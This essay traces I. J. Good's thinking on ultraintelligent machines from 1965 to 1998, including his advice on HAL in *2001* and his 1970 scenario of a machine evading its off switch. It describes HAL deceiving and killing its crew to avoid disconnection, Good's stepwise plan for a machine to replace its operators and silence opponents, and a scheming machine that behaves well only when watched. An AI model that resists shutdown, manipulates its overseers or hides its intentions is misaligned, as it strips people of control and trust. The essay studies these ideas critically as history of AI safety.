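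His comments on science fiction are ambiguous too. Immediately after the docility condition, he remarked that people seldom made "this point" outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He probably meant the point about the explosion, because the next two paragraphs are about the machine that refuses to design a better one and about Bowden overlooking the explosion. If he meant that a machine might need controlling, the remark is a warning.

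Good was clearer at the end of the passage, where he said that people would fear and respect the machines and perhaps even love them. He added that these remarks might appear fanciful but seemed to him "very real and urgent". The urgency applies to the fear as well as the love, so Good saw the danger, but he argued in the paper as a whole for going ahead. He spent far more space on how to build the machine than on what might go wrong, and he proposed no work on the dangers he raised.

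### If the machine might not be docile

The docility condition is consistent with the opening sentence, which means that people will not survive without the machine. That can be true even if the machine could escape control and destroy the people it was meant to save. A patient who will certainly die without an operation may reasonably accept one that kills most patients.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a docile machine would certainly save humanity and any other kind would certainly end it. If people build the machine, their chance of survival is then the chance that it is docile. If that chance is 30 per cent, building the machine is the better choice only when the chance of survival without it is below 30 per cent. Good's opening sentence in effect puts the chance without the machine near zero. If that is right, building it would be the better choice even with a 5 per cent chance of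 docility.

Good gave no reason to put humanity's chance of surviving without the machine near zero. His remarks about solving problems and surviving indefinitely show at most that the machine would help. The word "indefinitely" does offer some support. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction every year, and nothing ever reduces that risk, its chance of lasting 5,000 years is less than 1 per cent. A machine that removed the risk would then be necessary in the long run.

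This would not make the machine necessary soon. If the risk of extinction is one in a thousand per year, waiting from 1965 to 2000 lowers the chance of survival by a little over 3 percentage points. If it is one in a hundred, the same wait lowers it by about 30. The case for speed therefore needs a high risk in the near future. The Cold War is the obvious candidate, but that connection comes from Barrat and from a note Good wrote in 1998.

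The case for speed also assumes that people could not use extra time well. If a ten-year delay let them learn more about training machines, the first ultraintelligent machine would be more likely to be docile. If the chance of docility is 50 per cent now and the yearly risk is one in a hundred, the delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 55 per cent. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, 51 per cent is enough. Good may have thought such research hopeless, since he expected the machine to explain how to control it, but he did not say so, and somebody would still have to make the first machine docile enough to explain. In the IBM lecture he had looked for ways to give people more time to adapt, but in 1965 he asked only for the machine to come early.

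Good had no plan for an ultraintelligent machine that turned out not to be docile. When he wrote about switching one off or dismantling it, he was thinking about what would be good for the machine. He mentioned switching one off only once, in a discussion of sleep, where he suggested that it might benefit from periods of rest "but not by being switched off". He raised dismantling one as an ethical problem, alongside the question of whether a machine could feel pain.

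## 1965 to 1968: advising Kubrick on HAL

Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film in which a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills four of the five astronauts on board. Some writers credit Good with HAL. If they are right, the film might reflect fears he had about machines soon after he called for people to build an ultraintelligent one. Whether it does depends on when he worked on the film and what he told Kubrick, but there is much less evidence about what he said than about when he worked on it.

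### When Good worked on the film

Early in production, on 22 September 1965, Kubrick sent a memo to Roger Caras, vice-president of his production company, saying they badly needed a "mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes. He wanted somebody with an eye on the future, not a "stick-in-the-mud", and asked whether IBM could lend someone in England part-time. The memo appears in the British Film Institute article *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, which does not mention Good.

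Good fitted the description. He was then at Oxford, working on a plan for chess programming. IBM knew him from his assessment of the perceptron and had later offered him a job, which he told Banks he declined "after much deliberation". But neither Kubrick's memo nor Good's interview shows that IBM recommended him. The *Guardian*'s obituary of Good (2009) instead presents him as the obvious person for Kubrick, a keen chess player, to consult because of the 1965 paper and another called "Logic of Man and Machine". This is a plausible motive, though it doesn't explain how the two men met.

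The best evidence for Good's involvement is a photograph that Banks printed with his interview. It shows Good with Frederick Ordway, a space engineer who advised on the film for two years. According to the caption, it was taken at Borehamwood Studios, north of London, during the film's production.

Accounts differ on when Good advised Kubrick. Virginia Tech's obituary says that he "went to Hollywood briefly" in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific issues. Marc Brodsky, writing in 2015 for the blog of Virginia Tech's Special Collections, puts the work before Good's move to the United States in July 1967. The photograph supports Brodsky, since Good was then living in England, where Kubrick was making the film. The obituary may name Hollywood by mistake, perhaps because MGM, a Hollywood company, owned the Borehamwood studios. Cox says only that Good advised Kubrick "much later" than his work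 around his Oxford years, which is hard to reconcile with the film's opening in 1968.

Kubrick had settled on HAL's breakdown by the summer of 1966. On 31 August he asked Caras whether IBM knew that "one of the main themes of the story is a psychotic computer". Good could have influenced that theme if he answered the call of September 1965, but not if he first met Kubrick in 1967.

Good's recollections don't settle the matter. Banks's three-tape interview covers Bletchley, the perceptron and the Oxford fellowship, but the film comes up only in the caption. Good's curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good, Irving John* (2004), lists a few weeks' consulting for IBM and no work for Kubrick. Letters might survive among his papers. Virginia Tech's catalogue of the collection, *Irving J. Good Papers*, lists 14 boxes, which include correspondence and 36 bound volumes of articles, interviews and lectures.

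### The film academy

Good also reportedly joined the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, in 1995. The source usually cited is his obituary in *The Times*. If true, this would suggest that people in the film industry valued his contribution, although his election would have come 27 years after the film.

Good's curriculum vitae gives reasons to doubt this. It does not list the film academy, although Cox remarks that Good delighted in the awards he received and equally in those he declined, which he also listed. The curriculum vitae includes a "Man of the Year" title from the American Biographical Institute and a "Most Admired Man of the Decade" award that he turned down. It also records that he became a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 8 May 1985, and the academy's page on him, *Irving John Good*, confirms the year.

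The two academies have similar names, so an obituarist could have confused them, but that would not explain why the year is 1995 and not 1985 unless someone also got a digit wrong. The election's absence from Good's curriculum vitae is not conclusive either, since he also left out the film, and he certainly visited the studio. Still, the election is too doubtful to be evidence of how much he did for Kubrick.

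### Who created HAL

The strongest claim for Good's role in creating HAL comes from Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum. In a museum article that Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, Ceruzzi says he believes Kubrick set out to make a film about space and ended up making one about computers. He calls HAL the work of Good and does not think Kubrick or the writer Arthur C. Clarke had much to do with creating it.

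Ceruzzi prints a photograph of Good and Ordway on the set, which shows that Good was there but not what he contributed. Brodsky takes a similar but more cautious view, writing that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", and the evidence justifies his caution.

The main rival for credit is Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had built one of the first electronic learning machines. Neill (2023), in *The Legacy of Hal 9000*, credits HAL's "design and behaviour" to Minsky and describes Good as another adviser. She says that Minsky worked with Kubrick to define what HAL would look like. If so, the two men's contributions may not have overlapped, since Minsky could have advised on HAL's appearance and Good on how it talked.

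Both claims understate the role of Kubrick and Clarke, who wrote the screenplay together, starting from Clarke's short story "The Sentinel", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *“2001” Celebrates 50 Years* (2018). Kubrick's first memo already refers to "computer scenes", so he and Clarke had planned a part for a computer before he looked for an expert. He wanted help with what the characters would say in those scenes. An adviser hired for that might end up suggesting much more, but the memo is evidence against the idea that Kubrick had little to do with HAL.

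Kubrick also consulted IBM on details of HAL and later worried that the company would feel "swindled" when it learned that the computer went mad. Gizmodo's *Stanley Kubrick worried the psychotic HAL 9000 would offend IBM* summarises Caras's reply that IBM had no objection so long as the film credited it as only one consultant among many. Kubrick and Clarke both denied the frequent suggestion that HAL's name is "IBM" with each letter moved back one place. Clarke derived the name from the words "heuristic" and "algorithmic".

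On current evidence, Kubrick and Clarke therefore deserve credit for the story of a computer that turns on its crew. Minsky and Good probably helped make the computer believable, but the surviving accounts don't show how much each contributed.

### Minsky and Good in Clarke's novel

Clarke did acknowledge Good once in writing, in his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out after the film. In a passage quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, he explains how HAL's makers built its brain, writing that in the 1980s "Minsky and Good had shown how neural networks could be generated automatically". The networks replicated themselves according to a learning program, so people could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops.

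Clarke was writing in the 1960s about an imagined future, so he credits Good with a discovery that Good might make one day, not with any help on the film. But the idea is a fair extension of what Good had written about neural networks and about machines that design their successors.

Clarke adds that nobody would ever know the precise details of such a brain, and that they would be millions of times too complex for people to understand. Good had made a similar point in his 1962 note on machines whose logic their designers did not fully understand. Clarke could have got the idea from Good, from Minsky or from his own reading. It is the point in the passage most relevant to control, because a crew that cannot inspect a computer's reasoning has to rely on what the computer tells them.

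Good later wished that Clarke had written "1990s", according to the IEEE Computer Society. Its entry describes Good as a working professor, so it probably dates from before he retired in 1994. By then the 1980s had passed without anybody growing an artificial brain, and a later decade would have given the prediction more time. It would also have been closer to Good's own 1965 forecast, which allowed until the end of the century.

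Good's wish concerned only the date. He did not object to Clarke making him partly responsible for the technology behind a murderous computer, and in the early 1990s he apparently still thought the technology worth taking credit for.

### How HAL fails

Malevolent robots in earlier stories had relied more on strength than on intelligence, according to Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023). Audiences in 1968 were therefore shocked when HAL calmly told an astronaut, "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." HAL has by then been out of control for some time.

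HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna system is about to fail. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole bring the part inside and find nothing wrong with it. Mission Control then reports that an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. When the astronauts ask HAL about the discrepancy, it blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small spacecraft, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if it proves to be wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of three hibernating astronauts and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by hand.

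The film does not fully explain HAL's behaviour. After HAL is disconnected, a recorded message reveals that only HAL, of all those on board, had known the mission's true purpose, which was to investigate signs of intelligent life beyond Earth.

Clarke is more explicit in the novel. HAL's makers designed it to process information accurately and without concealment, but the mission's planners ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. The conflict causes HAL to make errors that it cannot recognise. HAL has never slept, so when the crew threaten to disconnect it, it takes this to mean death. It also has orders to continue the mission alone in an extreme emergency, so killing the crew both protects it and lets it carry out those orders.

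Neill instead reads HAL as becoming more self-aware and then showing human traits such as jealousy and anger. Some viewers may see it that way, but the killings in the novel make sense without jealousy. HAL has contradictory instructions and a reason to avoid being switched off, and a machine without feelings could have both.

### HAL and the docility condition

In 1965 Good wanted the ultraintelligent machine to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. HAL fails this condition before it hurts anybody. When the crew need to know what has gone wrong with it, it tells them that nothing has. In the novel HAL sincerely believes it has made no errors, so a machine could fail Good's condition without intending to deceive, if it didn't know the answer. HAL does deceive the crew about the mission, but only because people told it to.

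The astronauts suspect HAL because the second computer on Earth gives a different answer. Good's condition did not include such a check, and the merger of American and Russian machines he imagined in 1962 would have made it impossible to compare their answers. A second computer is of limited use if it has the same fault or helps the first.

HAL obeys the planners who sent it on the mission but kills people on board, which raises a further difficulty. Good wrote in 1965 as though "us" were a single group with a common interest in controlling the machine. His 1959 remedy was to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not specify which human beings or what to do when people disagreed. The planners could say that HAL was serving humanity by completing the mission.

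The story also depends on the off switch, which Good had scarcely considered. HAL shows that a machine with any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown if it learns of the plan, a problem missing from Turing's suggestion of cutting the power at strategic moments.

HAL is nevertheless a much easier case than the one Good described. It can talk, play chess and run a spaceship, but it is not an ultraintelligent machine and does not design a better one. Bowman beats it by getting through an airlock that HAL has not blocked. A machine that far surpassed him at every intellectual activity would presumably have blocked it. In the film, people regain control after four deaths, whereas an intelligence explosion would probably have left them no chance.

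### Whether HAL expressed Good's fears

No known evidence connects HAL's violence with anything Good feared. Nobody has published a letter, a script note or a recollection in which he tells Kubrick that a computer might turn on its makers, and the obituaries don't supply that evidence either. The Los Angeles Times' *Irving John Good*, a short notice from 2009, says that he advised on the science related to the film, much as Virginia Tech's obituary does. The two are probably not independent, since the Times notice cites the university for details of his death.

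Some details in the novel resemble Good's writing, but they are weak evidence that he influenced it. He had thought that an ultraintelligent machine might benefit from rest but not from being switched off, and Clarke's HAL, which has never slept, is terrified of being switched off. Sleep, though, is an obvious comparison for anyone imagining a mind that can be turned off and on. HAL's skill at chess could have come from either Good or Kubrick, who both loved the game.

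Working on the film doesn't show that Good shared its pessimism either. IBM also advised on HAL, and presumably didn't expect its own computers to kill people. Good could have enjoyed discussing thinking machines with a famous director, whatever he thought of the plot.

Good had already thought of the danger, having named extermination as a possible outcome nine years before the film opened. The film also does not help explain why he became more pessimistic. His one reported comment on HAL is about which decade Clarke should have chosen, and the passage Barrat prints from the 1998 note mentions neither HAL nor the film.

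## 1970 to 1982: safeguards and ethical machines

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) described a computer that stops people from switching it off. It succeeds mostly by giving advice, unlike HAL in *2001*, released two years earlier, which kills four people and fails. Good also wrote about machines taking over and people dying out, and he called for an association to consider the dangers, which he had not done in 1959, 1962 or 1965. He expressed more worry in this paper than in any of his other known writings on machines before the 1998 note.

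### The 1970 forecast

The paper takes up 13 pages of the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Good reviewed the history of computers and programs to predict what would come next. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, eight of which already existed. His list included a machine from his wartime codebreaking, which was still secret, and for a while people knew the paper mainly for that disclosure. Ten years later Randell (1980) was able to publish a history of Colossus with official photographs.

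Good repeated his 1965 argument and concluded that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He apparently gave the date as 1993 or 1994, about 15 years after the 1978 date in his earliest forecasts. He emphasised both the machine's promise and its dangers, and briefly discussed many other uses for computers, some of which extended things people had already begun to do.

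He also proposed "press-button peace", which would be achieved through computerised cooperation between countries. The name plays on "press-button war", a common phrase for a war that someone could start from a control panel. The proposal resembles his 1962 idea that American and Russian machines would merge and bring about world peace. But it is in tension with his account, in the same paper, of how a machine could take power through the advice it gives, because governments that relied on a machine to keep the peace would find its advice especially hard to refuse.

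### An association to discuss the dangers

In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, Good wrote that even if there was only a small chance that the machine would arrive soon, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about it. He hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards, and to that end he wrote that "an association for considering it should be started".

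The argument depends on the size of the stakes. In 1965 Good had valued the machine at a megakeynes, or £100,000 million million. At that value, raising the chance of a good outcome by one in a hundred billion would be worth £1 million, enough to run a small association for years. A critic could say that the same arithmetic would justify an association for every imaginable catastrophe. Good could partly answer this because he thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine before the century ended.

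Good may not have thought the danger any more likely in 1970 than in 1965. He had already said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. That uncertainty is a reason to study safeguards, though he hadn't drawn that conclusion in print.

The 1980 deadline fits Good's other dates. In 1965 he had expected people working closely with computers to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. The discussion would therefore have finished before most of the money arrived, and about 13 years before he expected the machine. As in the IBM lecture, Good was trying to give people time.

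His proposal was more modest than the one in the 1962 chapter, where he wanted the United Nations to control a single machine. An association could only discuss the problem, but it could start without waiting for governments to agree or for anyone to build a machine. No such association seems to have been formed.

### Why people could not simply switch it off

Good wrote that some people had suggested preventing the machine from taking over by being ready to switch off its power. Turing had made a similar suggestion on the BBC in 1951, though Good names nobody in the passage that Muehlhauser prints. Good thought it was "not as simple as that" and explained how the machine could get round the switch.

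The machine could recommend its own operators and advise paying them well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good called the machine's opponents neo-Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. The machine could then get others to mock these opponents as "Ludditeniks". If necessary, it would have them imprisoned or executed.

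An honest adviser might propose every step up to the ridicule. High pay attracts reliable staff. Older operators have experience, and replacing them with robots as they retire puts nobody out of work. A manager who considered each recommendation separately would have little reason to refuse it, and by the time the purpose became clear, no human would be left at the switch.

In 1962 Good described a prosperous future in which machines advised governments and controlled robots. In 1970 he considered what a machine with the wrong motives could do in the same position.

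The plan is weak as a prediction because every step has to work. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, all five succeed only about a third of the time. A rule that no machine may recommend its own staff might stop the plan at the start. But Good was only trying to show that an off switch is not enough, and the machine needs just one successful plan to get around the switch. With ten independent plans, each with a 10 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 65 per cent of the time, provided that no failure led people to switch the machine off first.

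Cade, a writer whom Muehlhauser also quotes, had pointed out in 1966 a difficulty with limiting the machine's knowledge as a safeguard. A government that restricted the machine's information would get worse advice on politics and economics, and one that did not would in effect hand over control of the country. In any case, Good's machine would need to know only who might work as an operator, what they earned and how close they were to retirement.

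In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar argument about keeping a machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that a reply that takes them one second seems to take more than eleven days. Vinge had little doubt that after some years the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge's prisoner succeeds by having much more time to think, but Good's machine succeeds because people have sensible reasons to follow its advice, so in principle it could succeed even if it thought no faster than a person.

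Good did not explain in this passage why the machine would resist being switched off, though almost any goal would give it a reason, as HAL's did. This may be why he turned from the switch to the machine's aims. He wrote that the plan showed how careful people must be to keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "if possible, just as we should with politicians".

### Watching a machine's motives

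People judge politicians partly by comparing what they promise with what they do. They get help from rival politicians, who want to expose each other, and from journalists, who are often as clever as the politicians they cover. Voters can remove a politician they no longer trust. An ultraintelligent machine would be far cleverer than anyone watching it. If all such machines merged into one, as Good had hoped in 1962, it would also have no rivals.

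Good's "if possible" suggests that he saw some of this. He also put "motivation" in quotation marks. He had done something similar in 1962, when he argued that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. People would likewise have to infer a machine's motives from its behaviour.

Good's own measure of evidence shows how little observers might learn from a machine's good behaviour. Suppose that a docile machine behaves well every day and that a machine planning to take over behaves well on 99 days out of 100. A day of good behaviour is then 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01, times as probable if the machine is docile. That is about 0.04 decibans of evidence, far below one deciban, supposedly the least that intuition can detect. It would take about 229 good days to reach ten decibans, which multiplies the odds by ten. If the scheming machine never slips while anyone is watching, the multiplier is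 exactly 1, and even a century of good behaviour is no evidence. The machine in Good's story would look much like this until robots had charge of its power supply.

The novelist Thomas J. Ryan took concealment further in *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline. The novel's self-improving program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. If a program can do this, an apparently successful shutdown is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

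### Redundant, then extinct

Elsewhere in the 1970 paper, Good considered what would follow "if the machines took over and men became redundant and ultimately extinct". He had mentioned extermination in 1959 without describing a takeover. In 1970 he combined the two, 28 years before his 1998 note.

The 1970 wording also helps clarify the 1965 paper, where Good gave "the human race will become redundant" as the opposite of surviving indefinitely. In 1970 he put redundancy first and extinction after it, so in 1965 he probably did not use "redundant" to mean "extinct", though he may already have thought that one would lead to the other.

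At least one reader in the 1970s noticed both sides of Good's view. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), which Muehlhauser quotes, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated the opening sentence of the 1965 paper almost word for word, changing "depends" to "may depend". He added that the machine might instead take over and "render the human race redundant".

Good described a world without people with surprising calm. He thought the machines' society would remain complex but would seem to have no purpose, since nobody would be left to take an interest in it. If the machines were not conscious, the result would be what he called a "zombie world". He judged that this might not be as bad as the many human societies in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury. The utility of those societies, meaning their total happiness minus their total suffering, seemed to him negative, while that of a zombie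 world would be zero.

In an invented example, a society has 100 people, of whom 95 live in misery worth −1 each and five live in luxury worth 10 each. The total is −95 + 50 = −45, so on Good's reckoning an empty world is better. If the luxury is worth 20 each, the total is 5 and the society is better than an empty world. If all 100 people have modestly good lives worth 1 each, replacing them with zombies lowers the total by 100. Good compared extinction only with miserable societies, and he was not recommending it.

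The scale affects how to read his forecasts. If extinction is worth zero and a good outcome is worth one megakeynes, a machine with only a 10 per cent chance of turning out well has an expected value of a tenth of a megakeynes. Whether people should build it depends on how that compares with the value of human life without the machine. If that life is worth half a megakeynes, the chance of a good outcome has to be above 50 per cent. Good did not do this calculation, but his reasoning shows that someone can think extinction likely without thinking it the worst possible outcome. His later use of the word "extinction" is therefore weaker evidence of his feelings than it might seem.

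He also left open whether the machines would be zombies, with no feelings. In 1962 he had thought that machines might have feelings, and in 1965 he had asked whether a machine could feel pain. If they could feel, a world of machines might be very good or worse than nothing.

### What Good published between the two papers

*Ethical Machines* came out in 1982. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* places it on pages 555 to 560 of the tenth volume in the *Machine Intelligence* series, which Good's wartime colleague Donald Michie edited with J. E. Hayes and Y.-H. Pao. The bibliography includes only one other paper by Good from after 1965, the one from 1970.

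The papers of 1970 and 1982 are the known landmarks of this period, but Good may well have written about controlling machines elsewhere. A bibliography of his work at Netlib, an online archive of mathematical software, has 856 entries, and its compiler calls it far from complete. The compiler later found Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), which has 2,279. That list has labels for book reviews and informal papers, and Good made his first published remarks on thinking machines in a 1951 book review.

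### An adequate ethical machine

Good used the term "ethical machine" for a machine that can work out and apply ethical principles. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he pointed out that, after 2,500 years, the philosophical problems involved were "nowhere near solution". He asked whether people had to solve them before they could design "an adequate ethical machine", or whether there was another approach. He wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems.

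His own reasoning about the zombie world shows why the unsolved problems matter. Suppose a powerful machine judges actions by adding up happiness and suffering, and gives the society a total of −45. Killing all 100 people would raise the total to zero, so the machine has a reason to do it. Most people would be horrified. They might think that nobody may kill innocent people whatever the total, or that the 95 have a say in whether their lives are worth living.

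To prevent this, an engineer could add a rule against killing. But a strict rule would also stop the machine from killing one attacker to save a city. A rule with exceptions has to specify how many lives must be saved to justify killing one person, and whether that person's guilt matters. Philosophers have long argued over such cases, and the engineer would have to choose an answer before switching the machine on.

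Good's alternative follows from his 1965 definition. Working out ethics is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a far better moral philosopher than any person. His 1982 proposal also resembles the 1965 docility condition, under which people were to learn from the machine how to control it, except that they might now learn from it what is right.

People would find it much harder to check an answer about ethics than one in mathematics. In the 1962 chapter, Good had admired computer proofs of elementary theorems, some better than the programmers would have thought of. One showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. It compares the triangle AOB, whose sides OA and OB are equal, with itself turned over, BOA. OA matches OB, OB matches OA, and the angle at O is the same in both. The two triangles are therefore identical, so the angles at A and B are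 equal. Anyone who follows these steps can confirm the result without trusting the computer.

Nobody has a comparable way to confirm a solution in ethics. People could check whether the machine's theory was consistent and whether they could accept its consequences. If the theory agreed with everything they already believed, they would learn little. If it contradicted their beliefs, they would have to decide whether the machine had discovered something, made a mistake or lied, despite being much worse at ethics than the machine.

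In his 1970 paper, Good wanted people to finish discussing the safeguards by 1980, well before anyone built the machine, but in his 1982 paper he was willing to consider building it before anybody had settled the ethics. If an intelligence explosion followed quickly, the first machine could have designed several generations of successors before people understood its answer on ethics.

This suggests that he was less afraid in 1982 than in 1970. He would hardly have mentioned the approach if he had expected the machine to escape control before anyone could ask it a question. But "cannot be ruled out" is a weak endorsement, which he could have written even if he gave the approach only one chance in five of working, and he may only have been listing the options.

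### Learning ethics from cases

Later researchers looked for methods that don't need an ultraintelligent machine. In *Machine Ethics*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson (2007) suggested that work on ethical machines might lead to breakthroughs in ethical theory, because machines are good at testing what happens when someone follows a theory consistently. This is a more cautious version of Good's idea, in which people would propose the theories and the machine would work out the consequences, such as the deaths of the 100 people, before anyone acted on them.

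In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson discussed robots that help elderly people and face ethical dilemmas in everyday situations. Programmers can give such a robot general principles to apply case by case, and artificial intelligence can produce those principles.

An invented example shows how a machine might do this. A robot reminds an old man to take his tablets, and one day he refuses. The robot can accept his decision or call a doctor, so respect for his wishes conflicts with concern for his health. Suppose that people rate the harm from missing a tablet from 0 to 10, and tell the robot to accept a refusal when the harm is 2 and call the doctor when it is 8. Any threshold between 2 and 8 fits both answers, so the examples do not yet determine what the robot should do when the harm is 5. If people add that it should accept at 4 and call at 6, the range narrows, but 5 is still undecided.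 When people disagree about 5, more examples will not settle the matter, and the robot faces a small version of the problems that Good thought nobody had solved.

If this robot made a mistake, a relative could notice and unplug it, which would limit the harm. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that machines with general abilities far beyond people's raise ethical issues quite distinct from those of existing automation. Good's story about the power supply illustrates one difference, since an ultraintelligent machine might be able to stop anyone from unplugging it.

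### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Even if the robot has learned the threshold perfectly and can predict what a good nurse would do in every case, it might not do the same. If its makers have set it to keep down calls to doctors, it can use its knowledge to work out which calls it can skip without anybody complaining.

The main objection to relying on a machine's grasp of ethics is that the better a machine understands what people value, the better it can imitate a machine that shares those values. Its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody can stop it. This objection applies with more force to cleverer machines.

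Good's own definitions allow a machine to be ultraintelligent without being ethical. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers intellectual activities, and keeping a promise is not one. In the IBM lecture he had described learning as an organisation improving its procedures while its aim stays the same. A machine that learns ethics in this sense gets better at whatever it was already trying to do. His 1959 remedy, to give machines the aim of serving human beings, addressed this problem directly.

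Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012), in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, cite psychological research in which people associated intelligence with being careful and correct, and were less likely to associate it with dishonesty. Someone who thinks of intelligence this way could easily assume that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be more honest.

An old philosophical reply to the objection draws on Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong. Some philosophers still think that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If that is true of machines, one that solved the problems of ethics would begin to care about the solution. But the machine might understand ethics as an anthropologist understands a foreign custom, able to describe it and predict what its followers will do without feeling bound by it. Even a machine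 with some motive to do right could have a stronger motive to do something else.

Good's approach could also work without the machine acting on its own answer. People could ask an ultraintelligent machine to solve the problems and then use the solution to build a separate ethical machine. The first machine would only have to be honest about philosophy, just as the docility condition only required it to be honest about control. But it might still give advice for its own purposes, a danger Good described in 1970. A machine trying to stay switched on might offer a theory of ethics in which switching off machines is wrong, and people could not easily tell whether the theory was true.

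In the 1982 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good does not explain why the machine would answer honestly or why it would do what it had found to be right. He must have been aware of the difficulty, because twelve years earlier he had told people to watch the motives of machines as well as their abilities.

Good's 1959 remedy assumed that people could say what they wanted from the machines, but Minsky doubted this. In a 1984 warning that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, he wrote that human goals are ambiguous. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, because the slightest careless accident in their design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

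## 1998: "survival" becomes "extinction"

In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He wrote one in the third person and used it to correct the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. According to Barrat, no one read it aloud at the ceremony.

### What the award was for

The IEEE Computer Society created the Computer Pioneer Award in 1981 for people whose main contribution to computing was at least fifteen years old. Good was the only recipient in 1998. The society's page for the award, *Computer Pioneer Award in Honor of the Women of ENIAC* (its present name), gives the reason for each choice. Good's citation covers his work as a cryptologist and statistician at Bletchley Park and his part in Colossus and, after the war, the Manchester Mark I computer, but it does not mention the 1965 paper.

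The paper was 33 years old, so its age did not rule it out. The society had already honoured people for artificial intelligence, including John McCarthy in 1985 and, in 1995, Marvin Minsky, whom Clarke named with Good as a creator of HAL's brain. But it chose Good for his early work on computers.

Good told Banks that he hadn't done much on the Manchester computer, one of the items in the citation. He had written about 90 pages of notes and thought of a way for users to rebuild the machine's elementary instructions to speed up particular programs, but nobody took up the idea.

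The award was for other work, so it gave him no particular reason to mention ultraintelligent machines. Yet in summarising a long career, he picked out one sentence from 1965 and said it was probably wrong. He also had every reason to expect a roomful of computer professionals to hear him. This suggests that he meant the correction seriously.

### The text of the note

The biography covers the milestones of Good's life, including his work with Turing at Bletchley. The passage about machines, as Barrat prints it, goes as follows:

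1. Good names the 1965 paper and quotes its opening sentence about survival.
2. He dates those words to the Cold War and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'"
3. He gives his opinion that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over."
4. He compares people to lemmings.
5. He repeats his 1965 prediction that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image."

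Good's use of the third person is no reason to doubt that the opinions in the note were his own. Barrat calls it playful, and it may have been, but people often write their biographies that way when they expect somebody else to read them aloud. Good also used the third person in the curriculum vitae that Virginia Tech posted in 2004, where he wrote that "Good cannot legally prove" his childhood discovery of irrational numbers but can defend it.

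### The Cold War and the word "suspects"

Good correctly says that he wrote the 1965 sentence during the Cold War, but this only dates the sentence. The "now" that follows can lead readers to think that he changed his mind because the Cold War had ended, though he doesn't say so. He also doesn't say that the original sentence was wrong when he wrote it. He may have thought that it was right in 1965 but no longer right in 1998.

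The word "now" does not show when he changed his mind either. He could have done so at any time in the preceding 33 years, and he had already written in 1970 about people becoming extinct after a machine takeover.

"Suspects" expresses less certainty than a conclusion, as when a doctor who suspects a disease orders a test before starting treatment. The word could fit a probability of 40 or 80 per cent.

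### What the new sentence would mean

With Good's replacement, the sentence reads, "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Taken literally, this is an odd claim that reverses his view of a world without the machine. The 1965 sentence meant that people would not survive without the machine, and the new one means that they would not die out without it.

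Taken literally, the sentence does not imply that the machine would cause extinction. A house fire depends on oxygen, but the oxygen in most houses never leads to a fire.

The new sentence also keeps the word "early". If extinction depends on building the machine early, building it later might be safe. That would be an important concession, because Good gave no argument in 1965 against taking more time.

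He probably didn't intend either point. He was changing one word for effect, and in the next sentence he says that people cannot prevent a takeover, which would make advice about timing useless. The natural reading is that he suspected the machine would cause human extinction. But it is hard to find a precise forecast in the revised sentence, because he took its grammar from a sentence with the opposite purpose.

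### Takeover and extinction

Good was more confident about the takeover than about extinction. He "suspects" extinction, but he "thinks" that people "cannot" prevent the machines from taking over. That makes sense if he expected extinction to result from a takeover, because a takeover that leads to extinction can't be more probable than a takeover of any kind.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Good gave a takeover a 90 per cent chance and thought a takeover would lead to extinction 60 per cent of the time. His chance of extinction by this route would then be 54 per cent, and his chance that machines take over and people survive would be 36 per cent. Good had described futures of the second kind himself, including the utopia of 1959 in which machines do all the work, and the 1998 passage does not rule them out.

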